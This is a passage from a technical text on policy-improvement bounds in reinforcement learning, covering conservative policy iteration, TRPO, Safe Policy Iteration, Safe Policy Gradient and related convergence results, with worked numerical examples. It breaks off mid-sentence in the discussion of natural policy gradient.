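The front-and-back task produces the same sequence of policies under gradient steps and greedy switches, but the two kinds of oscillation need different remedies. A gradient step is proportional to the slope, which shrinks to zero at a smooth optimum. Shortening the steps therefore ends an oscillation caused by overshooting with exact gradients, and any step size below 1 is short enough in the example. A greedy switch is the same size whether one action looks much better or only slightly better. Metelli and colleagues cite several earlier studies that identify this discontinuity as the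 key source of oscillation. Making smaller changes to the value estimates does not remove the discontinuity, as chattering shows, because the policy still flips whenever the estimates cross the boundary. The remedy has to limit the change in the policy itself, for instance by mixing a small share of the greedy policy into the old one.

Policy-gradient and greedy methods also differ in what they optimize. An exact policy gradient is the gradient of the true return, so sufficiently small steps along it cannot lower that return by following a false estimate. Greedy methods choose the actions with the highest estimated values, even when those estimates are wrong. Actor-critic methods fall between the two. They converge to a local optimum under standard step-size conditions if the critic meets the compatibility condition of Sutton and colleagues and learns from complete episodes. A critic that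 instead learns from its own estimate at the next step can introduce errors into the gradient.

A fall in return can look like policy oscillation but have another cause. Wagner considers numerical instability, possibly combined with too little exploration, the more likely cause of the sharp fall in the scores of greedy methods in the game of Tetris. Researchers had for years treated this fall as a standard case of oscillation. When Wagner reran the task, he found mostly short-lived oscillations, but the matrices behind the value estimates had become so badly conditioned that small errors in the data could cause huge errors in the result. Smaller policy changes or a softer choice of actions would not repair such estimates.

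## Bounding the damage an update can do

The error of the surrogate objective is small when the old and new policies are close. If we can calculate the largest error a policy change could cause, we can guarantee that the return rises whenever the surrogate gain is larger than that error.

### Conservative policy iteration

To prevent the oscillation that full greedy switches cause, Kakade and Langford make only a partial switch. Let $\pi^+$ be a target policy that usually, but not always, takes the actions with the highest values. The new policy is a mixture,

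$$\pi'(a|s)=(1-\alpha)\,\pi(a|s)+\alpha\,\pi^+(a|s).$$

At every decision the program in effect tosses a biased coin. It follows the target with probability $\alpha$ and the old policy otherwise.

The case for moving towards a target depends on its policy advantage, the average advantage of its actions over the states that the old policy visits:

$$\mathbb A=\sum_s d_\pi(s)\sum_a\pi^+(a|s)A_\pi(s,a).$$

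The procedure, conservative policy iteration, needs a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and the maximum reward $R$. It uses normalised values, which are ordinary values multiplied by $1-\gamma$, so that they lie between 0 and $R$.

1. Estimate the advantages of the current policy and find a target whose policy advantage is within $\varepsilon$ of the highest possible.
2. Run the current policy again to estimate the target's policy advantage to within $\varepsilon/3$. Call the estimate $\hat{\mathbb A}$.
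3. Stop if $\hat{\mathbb A}$ is below $2\varepsilon/3$.
4. Otherwise mix in a share $\alpha=(1-\gamma)(\hat{\mathbb A}-\varepsilon/3)/(4R)$ of the target and go back to step 1.

Ordinary regression is enough for step 1 if its average error over the visited states stays below $\varepsilon/2$. A full greedy switch requires a small error even in the worst state, which is much harder to achieve.

The improvement bound behind step 4 is

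$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)\ \ge\ \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb A-\frac{2\alpha\gamma\,\bar A^+_{\max}}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right),$$

where $\bar A^+_{\max}$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the target's expected advantage. The first term is the surrogate gain and grows in proportion to $\alpha$. The second is the penalty for the shift in visits and grows roughly with $\alpha^2$. If the policy advantage is positive, a small enough share therefore always improves the return, even when the target is worse than the old policy in some states.

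Replacing $\bar A^+_{\max}$ by its upper limit $R$ and simplifying gives a best share of $\alpha=(1-\gamma)\mathbb A/(4R)$ and a guaranteed gain of $\mathbb A^2/(8R)$. With $\gamma=0.99$, $R=1$ and $\mathbb A=0.1$, these are

$$\alpha=\frac{0.01\times0.1}{4}=0.00025,\qquad \text{gain}\ \ge\ \frac{0.1^2}{8}=0.00125.$$

The new policy follows the target policy in one out of 4,000 decisions. The surrogate gain is 0.0025, and the penalty halves it to 0.00125. At that rate, raising the normalised return from its minimum of 0 to its maximum of 1 would take 800 updates.

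Kakade and Langford state that the bound is exact for every $\alpha$ in a two-state example, which they do not print. No better constant can therefore hold for all problems, and guaranteeing larger steps requires some knowledge of the particular problem.

### What the final policy is worth

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every update improves the return, the procedure stops within $72R^2/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, and no target then has a policy advantage of $2\varepsilon$ or more. The limit on rounds follows from the stopping rule, because when the estimated advantage is at least $2\varepsilon/3$ and its error is at most $\varepsilon/3$, step 4 raises the return by at least $(\varepsilon/3)^2/(8R)=\varepsilon^2/(72R)$, and the return cannot exceed $R$.

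This limit does not depend on the number of states, which was the main theoretical attraction. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $R=1$, however, the limit is 7,200 rounds. With two actions and $\delta=0.05$, the concentration inequality that Kakade and Langford use for step 2 requires about 360,000 runs per round, or up to 2.6 billion in total.

The stopping condition also has to say something about the distance to an optimal policy $\pi^*$. In normalised values,

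$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)\ \le\ \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\,\max_s\frac{d_{\pi^*}(s)}{d_\pi(s)}.$$

The last factor, which is at least 1, quantifies the measure mismatch. To limit it, the procedure starts its runs from a wide spread of states, so the guarantee of improvement at every update applies to the return from that spread.

With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the right-hand side is at least 20, but the gap can never exceed 1, so the bound is true but vacuous. Even with no mismatch, guaranteeing a gap of 0.1 would require $\varepsilon=0.0005$, which would raise the limit on rounds to 288 million. The theorem is much more informative about single updates than about the quality of the final policy.

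### A bound for any two policies

Mixtures are awkward for neural networks. The average of two networks' action probabilities is generally not something that one network of the same size can produce, so the program would have to store every earlier target. Schulman and colleagues removed this restriction. Let $\mathrm{TV}_{\max}$ be the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state, and $A_{\max}$ the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. Then for any two policies,

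$$J(\pi')\ \ge\ L_\pi(\pi')-\frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathrm{TV}_{\max}^2.$$

For $\gamma=0.99$ and $A_{\max}=1$ the coefficient is $4\times0.99/0.01^2=39{,}600$.

The proof compares two runs that use the same random numbers. If two action distributions are a distance $\alpha$ apart in total variation, we can draw one action from each so that the two actions agree with probability $1-\alpha$, a construction called a coupling. In a mixture, the biased coin that chooses between the two policies already provides a coupling.

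If both policies start in the same state and draw their actions in this way, the two runs pass through the same states as long as the actions agree. After $t$ steps, the runs are still identical with probability at least $(1-\alpha)^t$. For 100 steps, this lower bound is about 90% when $\alpha=0.001$ but only 37% when $\alpha=0.01$.

The surrogate sums the new policy's expected advantage, $\bar A(s)=\sum_a\pi'(a|s)A_\pi(s,a)$, over the states the old run visits, while the true return sums it over the states the new run visits. A pair of runs contributes equally to both sums while the two are still together, so only separated pairs cause an error.

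Even in those pairs the error is limited, because $\bar A(s)$ is itself small. The old policy's average advantage is zero. The new policy picks a different action with probability at most $\alpha$, and exchanging one action for another changes the advantage by at most $2A_{\max}$, so $|\bar A(s)|\le2\alpha A_{\max}$. The values in two different states can therefore differ by at most $4\alpha A_{\max}$, and the error at step $t$ is at most

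$$4\alpha A_{\max}\big[1-(1-\alpha)^t\big]\ \le\ 4\alpha^2 t\,A_{\max}.$$

Adding this up with discounting gives the theorem, because $\sum_t\gamma^t t=\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$.

This derivation explains both squares in the penalty. An error occurs only if the policies disagree twice, first in a way that takes the new policy to a different state and later when choosing an action there. The chance of both disagreements at any particular pair of steps is about $\alpha^2$. The sum $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ is the discounted number of such pairs, which is 9,900 for $\gamma=0.99$ and grows with the square of the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$. If the horizon is ten times as long, the policy change must therefore be one-tenth as large to keep the penalty the same.

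If rewards lie between 0 and 1, advantages can be as large as $1/(1-\gamma)$, which can add a third factor of the horizon to the bound.

The theorem can also guarantee improvement only for small updates. The surrogate gain is at most $2A_{\max}\mathrm{TV}_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and the penalty exceeds this once $\mathrm{TV}_{\max}$ passes $(1-\gamma)/(2\gamma)$, which is about 0.005 for $\gamma=0.99$. At that discount factor, the theorem cannot guarantee improvement in any task if the update moves more than half a percent of the probability in any one state. A slightly tighter expression from the last lines of the proof raises the limit to 1%.

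By the theorem, choosing the policy that maximises the surrogate minus the penalty never lowers the return for changes below the limit. The old policy scores $J(\pi)$ on this objective, so the maximum is at least $J(\pi)$, and the new return is at least the maximum. Schulman and colleagues note that the resulting steps would be very small in practice, so their algorithm, TRPO, limits the KL divergence instead of subtracting the penalty.

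### Averaging over states

The maximum over states makes the theorem pessimistic about changes in rarely visited states. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, replaced it with an average under the old policy's visitation distribution, $\mathrm{TV}_{\text{avg}}=\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,\mathrm{TV}(s)$:

$$J(\pi')\ \ge\ L_\pi(\pi')-\frac{2\gamma\,\bar A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathrm{TV}_{\text{avg}},\qquad \bar A_{\max}=\max_s|\bar A(s)|.$$

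The new ingredient is a bound on the shift in visits,

$$\sum_s|d_{\pi'}(s)-d_\pi(s)|\ \le\ \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathrm{TV}_{\text{avg}}.$$

In the coupled runs, the two policies can first choose different actions only in a state that the old policy reaches, so differences between them in states it never reaches do not affect the state visits.

Suppose the policies differ by 0.5 in one state, which the old policy visits a thousandth of the time, and agree everywhere else. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $A_{\max}=1$, the penalty based on the maximum is $39{,}600\times0.5^2=9{,}900$. In the averaged version, $\bar A_{\max}$ is at most 1 and $\mathrm{TV}_{\text{avg}}$ is 0.0005, so the penalty is at most 9.9. Data from the old policy are enough to estimate the average distance, whereas finding the maximum would require checking every state. However, $\bar A_{\max}$ is still a maximum, and in a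 large problem nobody knows it exactly.

Achiam and colleagues use the bound to find the worst outcome of a step that limits the average KL divergence to $\delta$ and does not lower the surrogate. The return can then fall by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\bar A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\delta=0.01$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\bar A_{\max}=1$, the bound is 1,400. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the return lies between 0 and 100, so the bound is vacuous unless $\delta$ is below about 0.00005.

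The bound also holds as an upper bound, which is useful when a robot must collect reward while keeping some cost, such as time spent in a forbidden area, under a limit. If the surrogate for the cost satisfies the limit, the true cost can exceed the limit by at most the same expression, with cost advantages in place of reward advantages.

### Why papers print different constants

The penalties in the literature have coefficients of 1, 2 and 4, and some authors measure policy change with a distance twice as large as total variation. In the notation used here, the penalties are as follows.

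| Result | Amount subtracted from the surrogate |
|---|---|
| Kakade and Langford, mixtures only, simplified | $\dfrac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\bar A^+_{\max}\,\alpha^2$ |
| Schulman and colleagues | $\dfrac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,A_{\max}\,\mathrm{TV}_{\max}^2$ |
| Achiam and colleagues | $\dfrac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\bar A_{\max}\,\mathrm{TV}_{\text{avg}}$ |
| Metelli and colleagues | $\dfrac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\big(\max_s\bar A(s)-\min_s\bar A(s)\big)\,\mathrm{TV}_{\text{avg}}$ |

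The averaged bound is in effect quadratic in the policy change, because $\bar A_{\max}$ shrinks along with the change. For a mixture with share $\alpha$, the new policy's expected advantage in each state is $\alpha$ times the target's, and the average distance is at most $\alpha$. Substituting both into the bound of Achiam and colleagues gives the result for mixtures, with its constant of 2. For general policies, $\bar A_{\max}\le2A_{\max}\mathrm{TV}_{\max}$, which gives the bound with the constant of 4, but with the average distance replacing one of the two factors of $\mathrm{TV}_{\max}$.

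Metelli and colleagues tighten the bound a little further. The changes in how often each state is visited sum to zero, so adding a constant to every expected advantage would not change the error. The penalty therefore depends on the expected advantages only through the gap between the highest and the lowest. If no expected advantage is negative, this penalty is at most half that of Achiam and colleagues.

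Differences in normalisation can also mislead anyone who copies a formula. Metelli and colleagues use unnormalised values and give the best share for conservative policy iteration as $(1-\gamma)^2\mathbb A/(4\gamma)$. The second factor of $1-\gamma$ compensates for a policy advantage that is larger by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. In the example above, $\mathbb A$ becomes 10 and the share is again 0.00025.

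The other concerns KL divergence. Schulman and colleagues convert their bound with $\mathrm{TV}^2\le\mathrm{KL}$, although Pinsker's inequality would halve the coefficient to 19,800. Metelli and colleagues write Pinsker's inequality with $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, but their distance is twice the total variation, so the correct expression is $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. Their version would make the penalty half as large as it should be.

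### The bound on the front-and-back task

The task in which the program cannot tell two states apart, with return $p(1-p)$, is small enough to compare the bound with the truth. An episode has at most two decisions and there is no discounting, so the sum over steps in the coupling proof has only one non-zero term, at the second decision. With advantages of at most 1, the penalty for changing $p$ by $\Delta$ is $4\Delta^2$. From $p=0.1$ the surrogate gain is $0.8\Delta$, so

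$$J(0.1+\Delta)-J(0.1)\ \ge\ 0.8\Delta-4\Delta^2,$$

while the true difference is $0.8\Delta-\Delta^2$.

| Change $\Delta$ | Guaranteed gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.0375 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 0.4 | −0.32 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | −1.92 | 0 |

The bound guarantees an improvement for every change below 0.2. The guaranteed gain is largest at a change of 0.1, where it is 0.04 and the true gain is 0.07. Every change below 0.8 actually improves the return, and the largest true gain is at 0.4.

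The penalty is 4 times the true error for two reasons. First, the proof allows the two actions in a state to have advantages of $+1$ and $-1$, a gap of 2, while the gap in the back state is 1. Second, the proof allows the separated runs to be in two states with opposite expected advantages, while here one of the runs has already ended and contributes nothing.

The guaranteed steps stop the oscillation. From any $p$, the bound is highest at $\Delta=(1-2p)/8$, which is an ordinary gradient step of size 1/8. Each update removes a quarter of the distance to the optimum at 0.5. After eight updates from $p=0.1$, the return is 0.248, against a maximum of 0.25. The ideal step size of 1/2 is only four times as large, so the guaranteed step is tolerably conservative.

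That penalty is moderate because the episode is short. For $T$ undiscounted decisions, the coefficient is $2T(T-1)$, which is 4 for two decisions, 19,800 for a hundred, and about two million for a thousand-token text.

### Larger steps from measured quantities

Conservative policy iteration uses worst-case values for two things that a program could measure: how much the target differs from the old policy, and how widely its expected advantages vary. *Safe Policy Iteration* puts both into the choice of the share,

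$$\alpha=\min\left\{1,\ \frac{(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb A}{2\gamma\,\mathrm{TV}_{\text{avg}}\,\big(\max_s\bar A^+(s)-\min_s\bar A^+(s)\big)}\right\},$$

where $\bar A^+(s)$ is the target's expected advantage and $\mathrm{TV}_{\text{avg}}$ is the average distance between the target and the old policy.

In this example, $\gamma$ is again 0.99 and the normalised policy advantage is again 0.1, and the target differs from the old policy during only a fifth of the visited time. In those states, the distance and the expected advantage are both 0.5; everywhere else both are zero. The share rises from 0.00025 to 0.010 and the guaranteed gain from 0.00125 to 0.05, both by a factor of 40. The two methods give the same guarantee in the worst case, where the target differs completely and the advantages are at both extremes.

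Including the distance also means that the greedy policy may not be the best target. It has the largest policy advantage, but a target closer to the old policy can have a higher guaranteed gain. When values are estimated, the greedy target may also change from one update to the next, so the policy never moves far towards any one target. Metelli and colleagues suggest keeping the previous target whenever its guaranteed gain is larger than that of the new greedy target.

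A second version of the method chooses a separate share for each state. It leaves the policy unchanged wherever the target has no positive expected advantage. In the remaining states it moves the policy by one common distance, or all the way to the target if the target is nearer. This version is more flexible, but its calculation is manageable only with a looser penalty based on the maximum distance. A third version chooses a separate share for each action in each state.

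With exact values, a single optimal policy and every state visited, the single-share method reaches the optimum in a finite number of updates. Conservative policy iteration only approaches it, since its share never gets near 1. Plain policy iteration would be faster than either, because switching fully to the greedy policy is safe when the values are exact. Cautious updates help only when the values are estimates. For that case, Metelli and colleagues also derive guarantees for a single update from a finite sample.

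### When the advantages are wrong

The theorem of Schulman and colleagues assumes exact advantages. *Reliable Critics* (Eshwar, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025; also titled *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration*) objects that conservative policy iteration, TRPO and Safe Policy Iteration all require accurate values for every state and action, which function approximation cannot provide. This objection is too strong for conservative policy iteration, whose theorem needs accuracy only on average over the visited states and explicitly allows for sampling error. It is correct for bounds that treat a critic's output as the true advantage.

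The general form of the theorem by Achiam and colleagues holds for any value estimate $f$, however inaccurate, if we replace the advantage with $r+\gamma f(s')-f(s)$, the usual actor-critic estimate. The penalty then contains the largest average of this quantity in any state under the new policy. When $f$ is exact, that average vanishes as the new policy approaches the old one, so the penalty is quadratic in the policy change. If the critic is wrong, the average does not vanish, and the penalty becomes proportional to the policy change, as the gain is.

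For $\gamma=0.99$, an average error of 0.01 in a single state gives a penalty of at least about $198\,\mathrm{TV}_{\text{avg}}$ for small steps. The largest possible surrogate gain is $200\,\mathrm{TV}_{\text{avg}}$ if the advantage estimates are at most 1. Reducing the step size does not fix this, because the penalty and the maximum gain shrink together.

Eshwar and colleagues change the policy evaluation instead of the update step. Their method, Reliable Policy Iteration, requires its estimate $f$ of the action values to be, for every state and action, no higher than the immediate reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state and action under the current policy. Repeatedly applying this one-step lookahead can then only raise the estimate, and it converges to the true values, so $f$ can never exceed them.

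Among the functions that satisfy this condition and are nowhere below the previous estimate, the method picks the one farthest from it. It then switches to the greedy policy without mixing in the previous policy. The estimates never fall, and each is a lower bound on its policy's true values. The policy's actual return may still fall from one update to the next.

How useful that is depends on how high the floor can be. In the front-and-back task, suppose the program stores one number per action, shared by both states. Action 0 earns nothing in front and action 1 earns nothing in back, so neither number may exceed zero, and neither can the floor. The floor is accurate for the two policies that always take the same action, but it is too low for the best mixed policy, which earns 0.25.

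For deep networks, the method replaces the strict conditions with penalties in the training loss, so the proof no longer applies exactly. The estimates still stayed below the true values in Eshwar and colleagues' experiments on inventory control, CartPole and an inverted pendulum.

### When the update cannot control every state

Mixing policies limits the policy change in every state by construction, but a gradient step on a neural network may change the action probabilities only slightly in the sampled states and greatly in others. The largest change over the sampled states may therefore be smaller than the maximum over all states, which the theorem uses.

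*Deep SPI* limits how much each action's probability can change, instead of limiting a distance between policies. In every state, the probability ratio $\pi'(a|s)/\pi(a|s)$ must lie between $2-C$ and $C$, for some constant $C$ between 1 and 2. Delgrange and colleagues prove that if each update maximises the average advantage within these limits, the values never fall and converge to the optimal ones. The theorem covers finite problems in which the policy gives every action a nonzero probability and the sampling reaches every state.

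With $C=1.2$, the total variation distance can be as large as 0.1 in every state, twenty times the 0.005 beyond which the TRPO theorem guarantees nothing at $\gamma=0.99$. This limit also does not depend on the horizon. The guarantee holds for larger changes because its theorem assumes more than TRPO's. The limits apply to each state separately, so the best update is the best one in every state. Leaving the policy unchanged is always allowed and has an expected advantage of zero, so the best update never has a negative expected advantage in any state. By the performance difference identity, the return therefore cannot fall, whatever the value of $C$.

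This argument fails with shared parameters. In the front-and-back task with $C=1.2$ and $p=0.49$, the surrogate still rises slightly with $p$, so maximising it pushes $p$ to the limit of $1.2\times0.49=0.588$. The return falls from 0.2499 to 0.2423, and later updates keep moving $p$ back and forth around 0.5. The probability ratios stay within their limits throughout, which keeps the damage small, but the guarantee of monotonic improvement no longer applies.

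Delgrange and colleagues prove further theorems about learned representations using a world model, a learned simulator that predicts rewards and next states. If the model's prediction losses are small on the current policy's data and the updates stay within the ratio limits, the model remains accurate for the new policy. A policy that improves in the model then also improves in the real environment, up to an error that depends on those losses. Small losses also keep states with clearly different values apart in the representation, so the network is less likely to treat a safe state and a dangerous one as the same.

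## Step sizes, sample sizes and convergence of plain gradient ascent

The bounds in the last section limit how far an update may move the policy. In plain gradient ascent, the practitioner instead chooses a step size for the parameters. To get a performance guarantee for a given step size, we need to know how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move.

### A guaranteed gain for each step size

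A function is smooth, in the sense that matters here, if its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance moved. (Many papers write $L$ for this constant.) If the return is twice differentiable, $\beta$ is an upper limit on its curvature. Along a step of length $x$, the slope can then fall by at most $\beta x$, and adding up these falls gives the smoothness inequality:

$$J(\theta+\Delta)\ \ge\ J(\theta)+\nabla J(\theta)\cdot\Delta-\frac{\beta}{2}\|\Delta\|^2.$$

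For a gradient step $\Delta=\alpha\nabla J$, the gain is at least

$$\alpha\Big(1-\frac{\alpha\beta}{2}\Big)\|\nabla J\|^2.$$

This is positive for every step size below $2/\beta$. It is largest at $\alpha=1/\beta$, where the guaranteed gain is $\|\nabla J\|^2/(2\beta)$.

In the front-and-back task, $J(p)=p(1-p)$ has a curvature of exactly 2 everywhere, so the inequality becomes an equality. The slope at $p=0.1$ is 0.8, and a step of size $\alpha$ gains $0.64\,\alpha(1-\alpha)$. The gain peaks at 0.16 for a step size of 0.5, falls to zero at 1 and becomes a loss of 0.07 at 1.1. This is consistent with the thresholds found earlier for this task. The bound based on total variation is equivalent to assuming a curvature of 8, which is why it gives a shorter step of 1/8.

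Few problems have a formula for the curvature, but one can measure it. In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2019) evaluate the return a short distance $h$ forwards and backwards along a random direction. The difference between the two changes in return gives the slope in that direction, and their sum divided by $h^2$ gives the curvature. At $p=0.1$ with $h=0.05$, the returns are 0.1275 forwards and 0.0475 backwards, compared with 0.09 at $p=0.1$ itself. The changes add up to $-0.005$, and dividing by 0.0025 gives the correct curvature of $-2$. With many parameters, random directions can easily miss the one with the sharpest curvature, so a measured curvature is an estimate and not a safe upper limit.

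### Which policies make the return smooth

Papini and colleagues derive an upper limit on $\beta$ without any knowledge of the environment except a bound $R$ on the size of the reward. They call a class of policies smoothing if three averages over the policy's actions stay below fixed constants, in every state and for all parameter values:

- the length of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)$, with limit $\xi_1$
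- its squared length, with limit $\xi_2$
- the size of the matrix of second derivatives of $\log\pi_\theta(a|s)$, with limit $\xi_3$

The return is then smooth with

$$\beta=\frac{R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big(\frac{2\gamma\,\xi_1^2}{1-\gamma}+\xi_2+\xi_3\Big).$$

The last two terms come from the curvature of the action probabilities at fixed action values. The first comes from the change in the action values, which adds another factor of the horizon because action values depend on everything the policy does later. Yuan and colleagues later proved the same result without the first term, according to Papini and colleagues, who use the smaller constant in their simulations of control tasks.

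Two common kinds of policy qualify. A Gaussian policy draws a continuous action, such as a motor torque, from a normal distribution with a fixed standard deviation $\sigma$ and a mean that is a weighted sum of features of the state. A softmax policy qualifies if its scores are weighted sums of features and its temperature $\tau$ is fixed. If the feature vectors have length at most $M$, the improved constants are

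$$\beta_{\text{Gauss}}=\frac{2M^2R}{\sigma^2(1-\gamma)^2},\qquad \beta_{\text{softmax}}=\frac{6M^2R}{\tau^2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The table gives their values for $M=R=\sigma=\tau=1$.

| Policy | $\gamma$ | Original $\beta$ | Improved $\beta$ | Best guaranteed step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.9 | 1,346 | 200 | 0.005 |
| Gaussian | 0.99 | 1.28 million | 20,000 | 0.00005 |
| Softmax | 0.9 | 7,800 | 600 | 0.0017 |
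| Softmax | 0.99 | 7.98 million | 60,000 | 0.000017 |

These constants must hold for the worst environment, so they can be far too large for a particular one. Suppose a softmax with one parameter chooses the actions in the front-and-back task, with a discount factor of 0.9. The true maximum curvature is 0.11, while the guaranteed bound is 600, more than 5,000 times larger. Going from $p=0.1$ to $p=0.4$ takes about 15,000 updates with a step size of 1/600, but only three with the step size that the true curvature allows.

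Neural networks generally do not satisfy the definition. Their derivatives can grow with their weights, so no constant holds for all parameter values unless the weights are bounded. A Gaussian policy with a learned standard deviation has a similar problem, because $\beta$ grows without bound as $\sigma$ approaches zero.

Ahmed and colleagues observed the effect of $\sigma$ when they trained linear Gaussian policies on simulated robots and searched for the best constant step size. For the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker, the best step size was ten times larger at $\sigma=1$ than at $\sigma=0.1$, whereas the formula would allow a factor of 100. More random policies also reached final rewards two to eight times higher on these robots, though the comparison used only five random seeds. On a third robot, HalfCheetah, randomness changed the curvature and the final reward very little.

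Ahmed and colleagues switched off the randomness before measuring these rewards. That is reasonable in a simulator, but a real machine has to carry out the random actions during training, so a larger $\sigma$ makes the objective smoother but the machine's behaviour worse while it learns.

### What sampling noise costs

In practice, the program has only an estimate $\hat g$ of the gradient. In the front-and-back task at $p=0.1$, REINFORCE without a baseline gives an estimate of 8.89 from the 9% of episodes that earn the reward and 0 from the rest. The estimates average to the true slope, 0.8, but their variance is 6.47.

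Noise adds to the squared length of the step, which is what the curvature penalises. With $N$ episodes per update, the expected gain is

$$0.64\,\alpha-\alpha^2\Big(0.64+\frac{6.47}{N}\Big),$$

ignoring the very rare batches that would push $p$ above 1.

| Episodes per update | Best step size | Expected gain | Expected gain per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.045 | 0.014 | 0.0144 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.080 | 0.0080 |
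| 100 | 0.45 | 0.145 | 0.0015 |

Single-episode updates give by far the highest expected gain per episode. Making each update unlikely to lower the return requires much larger batches.

### Safe Policy Gradient

Safe Policy Gradient, the algorithm of Papini and colleagues, is REINFORCE with a step size and batch size chosen to meet that requirement. Suppose that the estimate $\hat g$ is within a distance $e$ of the true gradient. Then $\nabla J\cdot\hat g\ge\|\hat g\|(\|\hat g\|-e)$, and the smoothness inequality gives

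$$J(\theta+\alpha\hat g)-J(\theta)\ \ge\ \alpha\|\hat g\|\big(\|\hat g\|-e\big)-\frac{\alpha^2\beta}{2}\|\hat g\|^2.$$

If the possible error $e$ is as large as the norm of the gradient estimate, $\|\hat g\|$, no step has a guaranteed gain. Otherwise, for a fixed batch, the best step size is $(1-e/\|\hat g\|)/\beta$. Papini and colleagues advise against fixing the batch size, because a batch that is large enough late in training wastes data early on. With a small batch, the user eventually has to decide whether to stop or collect more data.

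They instead choose both quantities to maximise the guaranteed gain per episode. The error shrinks with the square root of the batch size, $e=\epsilon/\sqrt N$, where $\epsilon$ depends on the allowed probability of failure, $\delta$. The solution is

$$\alpha=\frac{1}{2\beta},\qquad N=\frac{4\epsilon^2}{\|\hat g\|^2},\qquad \text{gain}\ \ge\ \frac{\|\hat g\|^2}{8\beta}.$$

The step size is fixed at half the best step for an exact gradient. The batch grows until the possible error is half the length of the estimated gradient.

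Papini and colleagues find $\epsilon$ by bounding the variance of the gradient estimate and applying Chebyshev's inequality. If the variance per episode is at most $\nu^2$, this gives $\epsilon^2=\nu^2/\delta$. Their variance bound for plain REINFORCE grows in proportion to episode length. The bound for the version that leaves out rewards earned before each action stays below $\xi_2R^2/(1-\gamma)^3$ however long the episode is.

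For the Gaussian policy in the first row of the table above, the variance bound is 1,000, so $\delta=0.05$ gives $\epsilon^2=20{,}000$. If the estimated gradient has length 1, one update requires 80,000 episodes and guarantees a gain of 0.000625. The return can lie between $-10$ and 10, and raising it by 1 would take 1,600 such updates, or 128 million episodes, if the gradient's length stayed at 1. Halving that length quadruples the batch size and divides the gain by four, so progress per episode falls by a factor of 16.

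These are worst-case figures, and measured variances are usually much lower. Papini and colleagues acknowledge the concern about the number of samples required and suggest estimating $\beta$ from data. The algorithm would then lose its guarantee, but they expect it to remain safe in practice because the other constants are so conservative.

### What "with high probability" covers

The probability $1-\delta$ applies to one update. With $\delta=0.05$, the probability that a hundred updates with independent errors all satisfy the bound is 0.6%. To cover a whole run, the failure probabilities of its updates must add up to at most the acceptable risk. For the 1,600 updates above and a total risk of 5%, each update may fail with a probability of about 0.00003. Chebyshev's inequality then requires batches 1,600 times larger, or 128 million episodes each. Sharper inequalities greatly reduce this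 factor but need stronger assumptions about the gradient samples.

The stopping rule in the 2019 version also needs care. The program adds one episode at a time and checks after each whether the batch is large enough for the current estimate, but the error bound holds for a batch size fixed in advance. Repeated checks make the program more likely to stop on an estimate that happens to be too large. A standard fix is to divide $\delta$ among the possible batch sizes, for instance by allowing size $n$ a failure probability of $\delta/(n(n+1))$, since these shares add up to $\delta$.

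A failed update does limited damage because the step is short. In the example, even if the true gradient has length 1 and points in exactly the opposite direction, the return falls by at most 0.003, five times the guaranteed gain. However, the guarantee covers only the average return, so individual episodes can still go badly under a policy with a higher average. Papini and colleagues assume that the reward accounts for every kind of damage.

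### What repeated updates reach

With exact gradients and $\alpha=1/\beta$, each update raises the return by at least $\|\nabla J\|^2/(2\beta)$. The total gain cannot exceed the gap between the starting return and the maximum, so after $K$ updates the smallest squared gradient norm so far is at most $2\beta/K$ times that gap. Gradient ascent on a smooth return therefore always finds a point where the gradient is nearly zero, though the return there may still be poor.

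Stronger results hold when a softmax policy has a separate score for each action in each state. The derivative of the return with respect to one score is then

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,d_\pi(s)\,\pi(a|s)\,A_\pi(s,a).$$

If the policy visits every state, all these derivatives can be zero only when every advantage is zero, and then no action would improve the policy. But the derivative also shrinks as $\pi(a|s)$ does, so the policy might in principle approach a suboptimal one while its scores grow without bound and its gradient tends to zero. In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2021) proved that the return converges to the optimum if the gradients are exact, the constant step size is small enough and the starting states include every state, though their result gives no convergence rate.

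*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) shows that the gap to the optimal value shrinks in proportion to $1/K$ after $K$ updates. In the simplest case, a single decision, the derivative of the expected reward with respect to the best action's parameter is that action's probability times the gap between its reward and the current average. If that probability never falls below $c$, the gradient's norm is at least $c$ times the gap. Substituting this into the guaranteed gain per update shows that the gap after $K$ updates is at most $2\beta/(c^2K)$. The general result has the same form, with additional factors for the horizon and for the mismatch between state distributions.

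The constant $c$ matters a great deal. In a single decision between rewards of 1 and 0, with a step size of 0.4, the better action goes from even odds to a probability of 0.99 in about 130 updates and 0.999 in about 1,300. If it starts at a probability of 0.001 instead, it first needs about 1,300 updates to reach even odds.

Natural policy gradient removes this dependence. For such softmax policies, it adds a multiple of the advantage to each score, without the factors $d_\pi(s)$ and $\pi(a|s)$. In the example, going from 0.001 to even odds takes 18 updates with the same step size, and the remaining gap then shrinks by a roughly constant factor per update. Agarwal and colleagues bound its gap after $K$ updates by

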